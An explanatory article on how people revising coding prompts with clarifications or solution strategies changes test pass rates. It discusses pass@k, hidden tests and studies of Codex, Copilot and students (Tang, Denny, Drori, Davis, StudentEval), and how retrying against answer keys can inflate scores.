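# Adding clarifications and solution strategies to coding prompts: effects on test results and on capability evaluation

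## Task descriptions, unit tests and what a pass rate measures

A language model is a neural network that works by continuing a piece of text, and a code-generation model is a language model that turns a description in ordinary language into a program. Programmers use such models to write software, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks with an automatic check for each one. When the program is wrong, a common remedy is to edit the description and run the model again. Some edits explain what the program should do, and others explain how to do it. Either kind can turn a failure into a pass, which helps the programmer but makes the score harder to interpret for anyone who wants to know what the model can do unaided.

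The task description is the natural-language text that tells the model what code to write. In many benchmarks it is a comment beside a function header, the line that names the function and its inputs. Here is a small invented case:

```python
# Return the second largest number in a list.
def second_largest(numbers):
```

The model has only those two lines to go on. Two short bodies suggest themselves:

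```python
return sorted(numbers)[-2]         # plain sort
return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]    # set version
```

Both solutions sort the numbers from smallest to largest and return the second from the end, but the set version removes duplicates first. For [4, 1, 9], both return 4. For [5, 5, 3], the plain sort returns 5 and the set version returns 3, and it is unclear from the description which result its author wanted.

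### From description to code, and why runs differ

A model produces code in small units called tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or pieces of punctuation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model assigns a raw score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software converts the scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks one token, often by a weighted random draw. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

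A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. If token i has score s_i and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(s_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(s_j/T) over all tokens j. Suppose the model has written `return sorted(` and only two continuations are likely: `numbers`, with probability 0.8, and `set`, with probability 0.2, at temperature 1. About two in ten runs will give the set version. At temperature 0.5, the odds favoring `numbers` rise from 4:1 to 16:1, so `set` comes up about 6% of the time. At temperature 2, it comes up a third of the time. At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, so the set version never appears, even though the model can produce it at higher temperatures.

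An early token affects everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this effect grows in coding agents, where a model also opens files, runs commands and reacts to the results. For example, an agent given the same bug report twice may inspect different files and design a different fix.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully remove the variation either. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this for the ChatGPT models of that time in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, the batch size changes with traffic, and the size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes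 out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. If two tokens are nearly tied, a far smaller discrepancy could change which one the model picks.

The same prompt can produce a program that fails the tests on one run and a program that passes them on the next. Rerunning an unchanged prompt to get a different program is called resampling.

### What counts as a pass

A unit test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. Researchers prefer this to comparing the program's text with a reference solution, because programs that look different can do the same thing. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made that argument in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. A HumanEval program succeeds only if it passes every test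 (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024).

The invented task might have three tests, where [4, 1, 9] must return 4, [5, 5, 3] must return 3, and [7, 2, 7, 6] must return 6. The set version passes all three. The plain sort passes only the first, so the task counts as unsolved, just as it would if the model had produced gibberish. If [4, 1, 9] were the only test, both programs would pass and nobody would notice the ambiguity.

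Test results can overstate or understate a model's ability. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe both errors in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. One HumanEval task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which loses the order, but it still passed the benchmark's few tests. Vague task descriptions can cause the opposite error, because a model may choose a reasonable interpretation that differs from the one the tests are based on. Liu and colleagues warn that this leaves "capable LLMs misjudged as incapable".

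Not every such failure comes from a vague description, though. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (Saberi and Fard, 2024) reproduces a HumanEval task that closely resembles the invented one. The function must return the second smallest element of a list, or None if there is no such element, and the description includes an example showing that [1, 1] gives None, so repeated values count only once. A DeepSeek code model nevertheless sorted the list and returned the second item, which for [1, 1] is 1, and it failed. This is essentially the same plain sort as in the invented task, but here the description included the information needed to avoid the error.

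### Visible tests, hidden tests and hidden requirements

A visible test is one that the model or the person revising the prompt can see, and a hidden test is one that neither can see. Benchmark papers often use "hidden" more loosely, for any test that is absent from the prompt. The difference matters a good deal once people edit prompts, because anyone who has seen that [5, 5, 3] must return 3 knows exactly which line to add. In *Conversing with Copilot*, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2023) rewrote descriptions by hand after looking at the failing tests.

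One precaution is to revise prompts using only some of the tests and to compute the reported score on the rest. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), the program that revises prompts uses 40–70% of the tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all visible tests failed hidden ones.

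Evaluators can fairly hide tests but not requirements, a distinction that *Relic* (2026) illustrates with file formats. If the description requires correct handling of all valid JSON files, a JSON file that the model hasn't seen is a proper hidden test. If the description mentions only JSON and CSV but the tests also require YAML, the evaluator has added an unstated requirement.

The test on [5, 5, 3] is not a fair hidden test, even though the list is ordinary, because the expected answer of 3 depends on a rule about repeated values that the description does not contain. An author who has only one reading in mind can easily leave such a gap without noticing. *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests* (2024) traces some of these gaps to the word "the". For example, "the integer" that appears least often in a list is ambiguous when two integers tie. *Active Task Disambiguation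 with LLMs* (2025) cites a HumanEval task that calls for removing all elements "that occur more than once". For [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the result could be [4, 3, 5], with one copy of each kept, or [3].

However, no description can state everything. *TestJack* (2026) notes that authors routinely leave out what they expect any reader to infer. Making such inferences is part of programming. It is a judgment call whether a competent reader should have inferred the rule about repeats, and how we assess the model depends on that judgment.

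### From one run to a pass rate

A single pass or failure is weak evidence of how likely a model is to solve a task, because results vary between runs. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval tasks for which the chance that one program from Codex would pass was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex would usually fail both of the last two tasks if it were run once on each, so the results would not show the difference between them.

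The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. The single-attempt rate is pass@1. To estimate pass@k for a task, Chen and colleagues generate n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-program selections that contain only failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. They then average over the tasks in the benchmark.

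Suppose ten runs of the second-largest task give two correct programs. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(8, 5) = 56 ways to pick five programs that all fail, out of C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The same ten runs give a pass@1 of 0.2.

Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate, which uses the observed rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, is biased. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward, so random error in the estimate of p pulls the average result below the true value. The formula with the binomial coefficients is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, although the estimate from any one set of ten runs can still be inaccurate.

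The choice of k affects what pass@k measures. If one model passes every task in a benchmark 20% of the time, and another always passes a fifth of the tasks and never passes the rest, both have a pass@1 of 0.2. At k = 5, the first model scores 0.67 and the second still scores 0.2. The best sampling temperature can also depend on k. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Higher temperatures produce more varied programs, which helps only if one success among many is enough.

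The formula also assumes that all n programs are sampled independently from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states. Someone who runs a prompt, edits it and runs it again has used two different prompts, so the result is not a pass@2 and needs a different name. The verbatim pass rate is the share of tasks solved from the original description, and the assisted pass rate also counts tasks solved from revised descriptions. If only failed tasks can be revised, the assisted rate cannot be lower than the verbatim rate.

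### Four lines someone might add

Suppose the model has produced the plain sort and failed. The person at the keyboard now adds a line to the comment.

"Count repeated values once" is a clarification. It specifies the correct output but leaves the method to the model, which could drop the repeats and sort, or go through the list once while tracking the two highest values. It still leaves some cases open, such as what to return for [5, 5], where no second value exists.

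"Remove duplicates, sort, take the second from the end" is a strategy hint, added text that tells the model how to solve the task. It also contains the clarification that duplicates don't count, so a program that follows it can't return 5 for [5, 5, 3]. If the model now passes, the cause may be the sequence of steps or only the clarification, and the pass doesn't show which. Testing the clarification on its own would help. If the model does as well with it as with the full hint, there is no sign that it needed the method. Removing the clarification from the hint wouldn't work, because "sort and take the second from the end" describes the program that just failed.

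"Given some numbers in a list, return the second largest" rewords the task without adding information, so both readings remain open. The rewording can still change the result, because different words produce different token scores. Rewordings are therefore a useful comparison, as they show how much the pass rate moves when only the wording changes.

Finally, the line might be "for [5, 5, 3] return 3", which gives away a test answer. A model could write a special case for that one list and fail on [7, 2, 7, 6]. Or it could generalize correctly from the example, in which case the line has worked as a clarification, as [1, 1] was meant to in the HumanEval task. Tests that stay hidden can show which has happened, even though the wording alone can't. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, found that putting the unit tests in the prompt nearly doubled correctness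 for some models, and that an instruction not to use them only partly undid the effect.

### Capability, elicitation and three explanations of a gain

Evaluators need a stricter definition of what a model "can" do than the everyday one, which a single correct program satisfies. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as behaviour that scores above a baseline on average across a range of similar queries and prompts, and that persists despite minor changes of wording. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire. Elicitation is work on prompts, tools or training that is meant to make a model show an ability it already has.

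By that standard, one failed run establishes little. The failure may come from an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as an observation rather than a diagnosis. The same caution should apply to one success after the prompt is edited. Someone could add "consider repeated values and empty lists before writing code" to every task in a benchmark without knowing any of the answers, but would have to solve this particular task before writing "remove duplicates, sort, take the second from the end". Calling both instructions elicitation hides the fact that the second gives the model a solution someone else worked out.

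When a model fails from the original description and passes from a revised one, there are three rival explanations:

- **A clearer task.** The model could write the set version all along and had settled on the other reading.
- **A supplied solution.** The added text did part of the work that the task was meant to test.
- **Extra attempts.** The revised prompt got a second draw, and with a success chance of 0.2 per run, two draws of the original prompt would already have succeeded 36% of the time.

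These explanations can all apply to the same gain, in different proportions. The second-smallest task from HumanEval shows how much a single case can reveal about the cause. After the DeepSeek model failed the task, Saberi and Fard ran it again with a piece of code that their system had retrieved from a large collection of Python functions, and it passed. The retrieved code was a nearly complete routine for finding the second smallest distinct value, and the passing program used the same algorithm. Since the original description already covered repeated values, the most natural explanation is that the retrieved code supplied a solution, but this is not certain. Saberi and Fard generated one program per prompt, always taking the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the pass. A changed prompt still gives the model another try, however, and an irrelevant piece of code in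 the same place could conceivably have changed its answer too.

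## Experts rewriting task descriptions by hand until the tests pass

In some of the first studies of prompt revision for code, the researchers revised the prompts themselves. They gave a model a question, checked the result against a known answer or a set of tests, and reworded the question if the result was wrong. They used the 2021 and 2022 versions of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on Codex. Current models are far better at short exercises, so the pass rates are out of date, but the rewritten questions still show how much of each solution came from the researcher.

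### Forty probability questions

In *Solving Probability and Statistics Problems by Program Synthesis*, Tang, Ke and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on 40 university-level questions with numerical answers. Twenty came from an MIT course, and the rest came from a Harvard course and an online catalogue of brainteasers for finance interviews. Codex had to write a program to compute each answer. Many programs estimated a probability by simulating random events, so the researchers accepted any result within 1% of the known solution.

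They first turned each question into a programming task, using three kinds of rewriting. The lightest adds a phrase such as "write a program that computes" to the question and changes little else. Another asks for a large-scale simulation. The third, called a concept-grounded task, adds definitions, theorems or problem-solving strategies. If a question calls for Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, they tell Codex to use the theorem. The prompt may also name a software library.

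With these rewritten prompts, Codex produced programs that Tang and colleagues judged correct for all 40 questions. They report no score for the original wording to compare this with.

Some of the rewrites still require Codex to work out the solution. In a question about dice, the rewriter kept the numbers and added an instruction to write a program. In a question about poker, the rewriter added a clarification explaining what a two-pair hand is. In other cases, the rewriter did the mathematics. One question describes a cereal box 30 cm tall in which the density of raisins at height h is 40 − h per centimeter, and asks for the probability that a random raisin is in the bottom third. A student has to see that the answer is the integral of the density over the bottom 10 cm divided by its integral over the whole box, which is 350/750 = 7/15. The prompt for Codex leaves out the raisins and the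 probability, and gives the instruction to integrate 40 − h from 0 to 10 and divide by a second integral from 0 to 30.

Codex did contribute something there. The rewriter mistakenly told it to integrate h instead of 40 − h in the second integral, which would give 7/9. Codex integrated 40 − h both times and got the right answer.

In another question, students must find c, given that c(x² + xy) is a joint probability density on a unit square. The one idea they need is that a density must integrate to 1, and the prompt for Codex includes the instruction to integrate the expression and set it equal to 1. In a third question, a drawer holds 50 coins, of which 10 land heads with probability 0.3, 30 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.7. Students must find the prior odds of having picked a 0.3 coin, meaning the odds before anyone sees how the coin lands. The only difficulty is noticing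 that the chances of heads don't matter. In the rewritten version, the drawer holds 10 white coins and 40 black ones, and the prompt includes the formula for odds. Apart from comments, Codex's program only prints 10/40.

Turning such instructions into working Python is a real ability, but a much narrower one than solving university probability questions. The perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because the rewriters had the answers and Tang and colleagues mention no limit on the number of rewrites per question.

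They also read the code, which caught errors that comparing numbers alone would have missed. One question asks how likely it is that a woman expecting twin boys is carrying identical twins. A program from Codex ignored the fact that both are boys and still got the correct answer, 0.5. Similar errors got through in other accepted programs. For the probability that Alice, who arrives at a random time between noon and one, arrives before 12:30, the program computes a/(a + b) with both values set to 0.5, which gives the right answer but has nothing to do with arrival times. The program for three of a kind in poker also counts full houses, although the prompt's definition excludes them. Its estimate should settle near 0.0226, about 7% above the true value of 0.0211 and well outside the 1% limit.

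### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Tang and colleagues wanted to know how much rewriting the questions had needed. They used Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

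Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.80 between the original questions and their rewritten versions in the MIT set, and 0.79 in the other set. The researchers compared these averages with the average similarity between different questions in the same course, and concluded that only minor changes were necessary.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure reflects what a text is about, not how much of the solution it contains. Adding "Set it equal to 1" to the density question gives away the only hard step, while the far longer explanation of poker hands gives away no method. *A Neural Network Solves and Generates Mathematics Problems by Program Synthesis* (Drori, Tran and colleagues, 2022), a study by an overlapping group that used the same measure, lists two questions with a similarity of 0.90. One asks how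 many four-digit integers have 2 as their hundreds digit, and the other how many have 2 as their thousands digit. The answers are 900 and 1,000. A change that turns one question into another can therefore get a higher similarity score than the average rewrite by Tang and colleagues.

The averages also cover only the final, successful prompts. If a rewriter's sixth version was the first to work, the averages exclude the previous five.

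### Copilot on 166 beginners' exercises

Denny and colleagues cited the work on probability questions as evidence that strategy hints are very effective, and wanted to know how well such editing works on the exercises that beginners get. They ran their study in July 2022 on all 166 Python programming problems from CodeCheck, a public website that tests students' programs. Two of the three researchers divided the exercises between them and followed eight steps:

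1. Paste the description into an empty Python file, leaving out any "your code here" comment.
2. Wait for Copilot to suggest code, and accept it.
3. Copy the code into CodeCheck.
4. Run the tests and record how many pass and how many fail.
5. If all of them pass, mark the exercise as solved and go on to the next.
6. If any fail, delete the code.
7. Look at the failing tests and add comments that clarify the exercise or suggest a strategy, without touching the code. Keep revising and retrying until every test passes or there is no obvious clarification left to make.
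8. Record the final description and how many tests it passed.

Step 7 is deliberately loose because the study was exploratory. The protocol doesn't set a number of rounds and never reruns Copilot on the unchanged description, so some of the later passes may come from extra attempts rather than from the rewriting.

| Type of exercise | Total | Solved verbatim | Solved after revision | Never solved |
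|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches (if/else) | 22 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Strings | 29 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Lists | 65 | 38 | 19 | 8 |
| Two-dimensional arrays | 50 | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 166 | 79 | 53 | 34 |

Copilot solved 47.6% of the exercises from their verbatim descriptions. With revised descriptions, it solved 53 of the other 87 (61%), which raised the pass rate to 79.5%. Whether those 53 should count toward a capability score is a separate question. The pass rate rose most on the 22 exercises on branches, from 18% to 77%. Thirteen of them had no function header, so Copilot started with less information, which may partly explain the increase.

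One exercise asks for the average length of the strings in a list that contain a given string s. If the list is cat, catalog, dog and s is cat, the answer is (3 + 7)/2 = 5. Copilot's first program correctly counted the strings that contain s, but then multiplied the count by the length of s and divided by the number of strings in the whole list, which gives 3 × 2/3 = 2. After this program failed every test, the researchers added three comment lines in which they told Copilot to count the matching strings, add up their lengths, and divide the total by the count. The next program did that and passed.

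The three lines are a strategy hint containing the complete algorithm. The original description was already clear, and Copilot's formula isn't another way to interpret "average length". The three lines also don't settle the one case the description leaves open, a list in which no string contains s. The new program would divide by zero in that case, but CodeCheck doesn't test it.

In a second exercise, the program must move all negative numbers in a list to the front and all positive ones to the back, keeping their original order. For [3, −1, 4, −2] the result should be [−1, −2, 3, 4]. Copilot's program swapped only the first positive number with the first negative one, which gives [−1, 3, 4, −2]. The revised description added instructions to put the negative numbers in one list and the positive numbers in another, then join the two. This worked, although the new program treats 0 as positive.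 Neither the description nor the tests cover 0, and Denny and colleagues point out that a fuller set of tests might have forced another revision.

At least one exercise had an incorrect description. It specifies a list "of length n" that repeats the numbers from 0 to k − 1, but the tests require n full repetitions. With n = 2 and k = 3, the list should have two items according to the description but six according to the tests. Copilot passed after the researchers added an instruction to generate the numbers from 0 to k − 1 and repeat them n times, which both corrected the description and supplied the method.

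Denny and colleagues don't count how many of the 53 successes came from clarifications and how many from strategy hints. They report that the most successful additions tended to resemble pseudocode, step-by-step instructions halfway between English and a program. One exercise asked for code to shift the rows of an array to the right. The description already said to put a 0 in the leftmost column and discard the rightmost value, but Copilot kept moving that value to the front. It succeeded when given two numbered steps specifying which value to remove and where to insert the 0. In their conclusion, they also describe the successful prompts as containing "explicit algorithmic hints". I would guess from this that more of the 53 successes came from strategy hints than from clarifications, but the paper prints too few examples to establish the proportion.

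### The 34 exercises that stayed unsolved

Writing out the algorithm was not always enough to make Copilot's solution pass the tests. For each of the 34 failures, the author who had not operated Copilot compared the original description, the revised one and a solution written by hand, then sorted the failures into four categories.

The largest category, "conceptual", has 15 exercises. Each involves one of six ideas, such as swapping the neighbors of an element, taking half of a string of odd length, or finding the center of a two-dimensional array. Copilot failed every exercise in the whole set that involved any of the six. Denny and colleagues suspect that they had not explained the ideas in enough detail, but it's hard to see what further explanation would have helped in one of their own examples. The exercise asks for the characters on either side of a given character to change places,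 so that Hello-world becomes Hellw-oorld. They added comments telling Copilot to find the character, find its left and right neighbors, swap them, and change nothing else.

They attributed another 11 failures to "verbose prompts". One such exercise asks for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on up to n copies of n, and adding four lines to describe the pattern did not help. Codex was known to get rapidly worse as a chain of instructions grew, so length is a plausible cause. But people also write longer prompts when shorter ones have failed, so the length may instead reflect how hard the exercise is.

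Four exercises had "poor prompts": both versions of the description omitted something the solution needed, such as how to treat an array with a single row. The last four were "ambiguous". For example, reversing the diagonals of a square grid could mean exchanging the elements of the two diagonals or reversing the order within each. The revisions to these four descriptions kept the ambiguity or made it worse, so a better clarification might have produced more passes. One person assigned all the labels, and Denny and colleagues present them only as possible causes.

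Copilot still sometimes failed when the prompt spelled out the steps, so its 53 successes required more than copying, even where the hint contained the whole algorithm.

### Davis's objection: retrying only when the answer is wrong

A dispute over university mathematics questions raised the separate problem of when a prompt gets changed. In a January 2022 manuscript, Drori and colleagues reported correct answers to every question in a random sample from seven university courses and a competition benchmark. When the first prompt didn't work, they edited it interactively "until reaching the correct answer".

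*A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the version published that August, separates automatic results from manual ones. Codex solved 71% of the course questions zero-shot, without worked examples in the prompt. Few-shot prompting, which adds such examples, raised the figure to 81%, and the researchers prompted by hand for the remaining 19%. In the few-shot stage, software looked up the solved question most similar to each unsolved one and put that question and its Codex-written program into the prompt. If the result was still wrong, the software added the next most similar question and its program, up to a total of five examples.

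Davis (2022), in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems*, asked how the system could know that its zero-shot attempt had failed. A crash would be a legitimate signal, because it can be detected without knowing the right answer. But if crashes were the only signal, some programs would have run normally and printed wrong answers, and the paper describing the system gave no sign of any. Davis thought it more likely that the system was checking its output against the recorded solutions. That would technically be cheating, though Davis did not suspect bad faith, and the few-shot results would have to be removed or carry "a very large asterisk".

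The published paper supports this, stating that the software added another example if the code "does not output the correct answer". Davis (2023), in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, also presents this procedure as fact and calls the 81% figure "highly misleading". Drori and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly.

Checking against the answer key can inflate the score even though the answer itself never entered the prompt. One of the questions asks whether an infinite series converges or diverges. With only two possible answers, a system that tries again only after a wrong one will be right as soon as its answer changes, whatever caused the change. Without the key, the system would have to decide for itself when to try again, and it would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The key prevents this, so the score can't go down.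 The worked examples may well have also helped, but this design can't show by how much.

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on university assessment questions using eight prompting strategies. A majority vote over the eight answers, which requires no knowledge of the subject, was right for about 65.8% of the questions. At least one of the eight was right for 85.1%. Someone able to recognize the correct answer could therefore gain up to 19 points over the majority vote from the same outputs. The 10 points that Drori and colleagues gained from up to five further prompts are well within that range, though their questions and model were different.

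A later paper from the same line of work, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023, with Drori as last author), explicitly describes retrying questions until the answers pass. GPT-4 compared each answer with the official solution and graded it from 0 to 5. Any question that scored below 5 went on to the next prompting method: worked examples, then step-by-step reasoning, then self-critique, then answers in the role of named experts. The paper reports solving 100% of 288 questions. Because the procedure kept trying methods until the grader gave full marks, the 100% reflects the stopping rule as well as the model.

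Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, also found that a significant part of the test data was contaminated in a way that revealed answers. They reran the questions zero-shot, and in a preliminary count about 58% of the first 96 answers were correct. This rerun covered only the first stage of the procedure, but it indicates how much the later stages and the grading had to add to the score.

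Davis also pointed out that a task can change when its prompt is revised. One calculus question requires finding a derivative "using the definition of a derivative", which means working it out from a limit. The Codex prompt in the January manuscript leaves out that requirement, and the program gets the derivative from a ready-made function in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The final formula may be the same, but the program skips the method the question was meant to practice. An editor can raise a score by deleting a requirement, and checking only the final output won't reveal the change. Denny and colleagues avoided this problem because they only added to the descriptions.

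### How far the objection applies to the Copilot study

Denny and colleagues also revised only the prompts that failed. They could look at the failing tests and write new text in response, whereas Drori and colleagues' software could use only the fact that an answer was wrong. Denny and colleagues then checked each revision against the same tests, which averaged 5.1 per exercise, and the protocol held none back as hidden tests.

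Researchers can keep test results from influencing a task description by settling its wording before they look at any results. Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues did roughly this in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (2022), which tested Copilot on textbook algorithms. One author summarized each description and compared it with explanations on popular coding websites. Another checked that it was correct and complete, and the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They resolved the remaining conflicts by discussion, and a third author with more than ten years of experience teaching algorithms reviewed the result. They changed descriptions because a reader found fault with them, not because Copilot had failed. The prompts still contain some solution strategy, because describing an algorithm such as merge sort means describing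 a method.

The tests on CodeCheck differ somewhat from the answer key Davis had in mind, because students using the site are meant to run them, whereas students in a mathematics exam can't find out whether an answer is right before deciding to try again. Denny and colleagues wanted to know whether someone can get from a failing program to a passing one by editing the description, and looking at the failed tests is part of that activity. But Davis's objection applies in full to the 53 revised successes if they are used to measure what Copilot could solve on its own. It doesn't apply to the 79 verbatim successes, because Copilot produced those programs before anyone had seen a test result. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to the 71% zero-shot figure of Drori and colleagues.

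The people editing the descriptions could solve the exercises themselves. They explained how to average the lengths of some strings in three short lines. A beginner who can't see why the first program is wrong may not be able to write those lines.

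## How students revise their prompts, and which revisions work

Beginners often have to write a task description themselves before they can revise it. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,749 descriptions that 80 students at three American institutions wrote for 48 short Python tasks. Each student had completed one programming course and worked on eight of the tasks.

Students saw a function header and a few tests, each with an input and its expected output, but no written description. They wrote a description themselves, and Codex generated the function from the header and that description, without seeing the tests. Software then ran the tests and displayed the code and any failures. Students could edit the description and try again, or move on, but they couldn't edit the code. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues,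 2024), which reports on the wider study of 120 students, explains that the researchers didn't provide a description because students in earlier research had often copied it.

For every task, the researchers checked that Codex could succeed from an expert's description, so a student's failure doesn't mean the task was beyond the model. Babe and colleagues also used other models to generate 200 new programs from each student's first and last prompts, to see how reliable the prompts were. The table's last column gives the results for StarCoderBase, an open code model.

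| Prompt | Number | Mean length in words | Mean pass@1 on new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, passed | 187 | 28.8 | 65% |
| First attempt, failed | 450 | 28.8 | 8% |
| Last of several attempts, passed | 185 | 37.8 | 52% |
| Last of several attempts, failed | 205 | 35.9 | 7% |

Students solved 29% of their tasks with the first prompt and 58% in the end. Extra attempts probably don't explain the whole gain, because the prompts that passed after revision produced correct programs about half the time on new samples, compared with 8% for the failed first prompts. Some of that difference may come from task difficulty, since many of the failed prompts were for tasks that the student never solved. Students who gave up had also made their prompts longer, apparently with no benefit.

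### The missing rounding rule

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used the same data to find out what the successful revisions changed. One task is a function called total_bill, which takes a grocery list and a tax rate. The first test has six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50, with a tax rate of 0.07 and an expected output of 15.44.

One student told the model to multiply the second and third items of each inner list, add up the results, and multiply the sum by the tax rate plus 1. The arithmetic was right, but the program failed because it didn't round the result of 14.43 × 1.07, which is 15.4401. The student then added a sentence telling the model to shorten the result to two decimal places, and the next program passed every test. The added sentence is a clarification because 15.4401 is a reasonable answer if the prompt doesn't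 mention rounding.

Lucchetti and colleagues call a piece of information about a function's intended behavior a clue. Four annotators who had taught Python listed the clues for 33 tasks. They then examined 303 sequences of prompts, each containing one student's attempts at one task. They tagged the clues in the first prompt of each sequence and recorded whether each edit added a clue, deleted one, changed its wording or detail, or left the information unchanged.

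The eight clues for total_bill cover the two inputs, the structure of the list, the multiplication, the sum, the tax, the rounding and the returned total. Most students solved the task on their second attempt by adding the rounding rule. One student who never added it first made a trivial change, then gave more detail about the list, which the first prompt had already described well enough, and finally added the missing clue about multiplication before giving up. Many others reached the same point, then added the rounding rule and passed.

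Across the 33 tasks, final prompts containing every clue passed 86% of the time, and those missing at least one passed 40% of the time. Lucchetti and colleagues write that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", which is hard to reconcile with a 40% pass rate. But when they inspected the exceptions by hand, they found that many of these passes depended little on the model supplying information that was really missing.

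Some students had put the expected answers into the prompt, and there were no hidden tests to catch a program that just returned them. In other cases the function header supplied the missing fact. Prather, Denny and colleagues (2024) report an extreme example in *Interactions with Prompt Problems*. The task, in a first-year course, was to return the capitalized first letter of each word in a string, and one student passed with only "Write me a Python function called initials(words)". Python's flexibility explains a third group of exceptions. The plus sign joins lists as well as strings, so a student who mistakenly calls the lists strings can still get correct code. Because of these cases, Lucchetti and colleagues treat 40% as an upper limit on how often prompts with only part of the information succeed.

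Some prompts failed despite having every clue. In a task to capitalize every other letter, three students got a program that capitalized the right letters but moved them to the front, turning "abcd" into "ACbd" instead of "AbCd". In another task, the function had to return the names of physicists in order of graduation year. Codex's program discarded the years before sorting, so it returned the names in alphabetical order. One student's failing prompt for this task differed from the passing one only in lacking a comma after "names", and it might well have passed on another run.

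### Why the clues may not deserve all the credit

The clues may not explain the whole gap between 86% and 40%, because nobody assigned them to students at random. A student who thinks of every clue may also understand the task better and write more clearly. One task has only two clues on its list, while total_bill has eight. Students may find it easier to write a complete prompt for a simple task, and simple tasks are also easier for the model.

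The annotators compiled the lists partly by noting what successful prompts had in common, so the result is somewhat circular. If successful students happened to mention an unimportant detail, it could become a clue, and prompts without it would count as incomplete. The annotators also drew on the experts' descriptions, and when they studied the exceptions, they found no student who seemed to be working from a different set of clues. These precautions reduce the circularity but can't remove it.

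Students stopped after a pass and could try again after a failure, so 86% isn't the chance that a complete prompt passes on a single run. Students with incomplete prompts could also retry, so the extra attempts may inflate both figures and don't by themselves explain the gap between them.

The result also doesn't separate the effect of clarifications from that of strategy hints. Most clues concern the inputs and the expected result, but the list for a prime-number task includes a correct procedure for checking whether a number is prime. On tasks this small, the two can be hard to distinguish, since a full explanation of what total_bill should return is nearly a formula for computing it.

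### Going around in circles

Students often edited a failing prompt and got a set of test results they had already seen, which Lucchetti and colleagues call a cycle. Prompt sequences with a cycle ended in success 30% of the time, compared with 72% of those without one. The success rate was 14% when the cycle had more than three steps. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a cycle takes at least two failures to complete, so students who passed on their second prompt can't have been in one.

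Of the edits students made within cycles, 90% involved missing clues, and three quarters only rewrote information already in the prompt. More than half of these rewrites didn't change the level of detail. Students escaped from a cycle in 44 sequences, 20 times by adding detail to an existing clue, 13 times by adding a new clue and only 7 times through a trivial edit.

A student in the course that Prather and colleagues studied made 30 attempts to write a prompt for a function that counts the zeros in a list. The examples on the screen showed that the function was named counter. The student spent more than 20 attempts on variations of the name, including get_number_of_zeroes and find_zero_character. The last prompt included the right name, but it asked for a function that counts the zeros in "a list of integers called counter", where counter could be read as the name of the list. That prompt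 also failed, and the student gave up.

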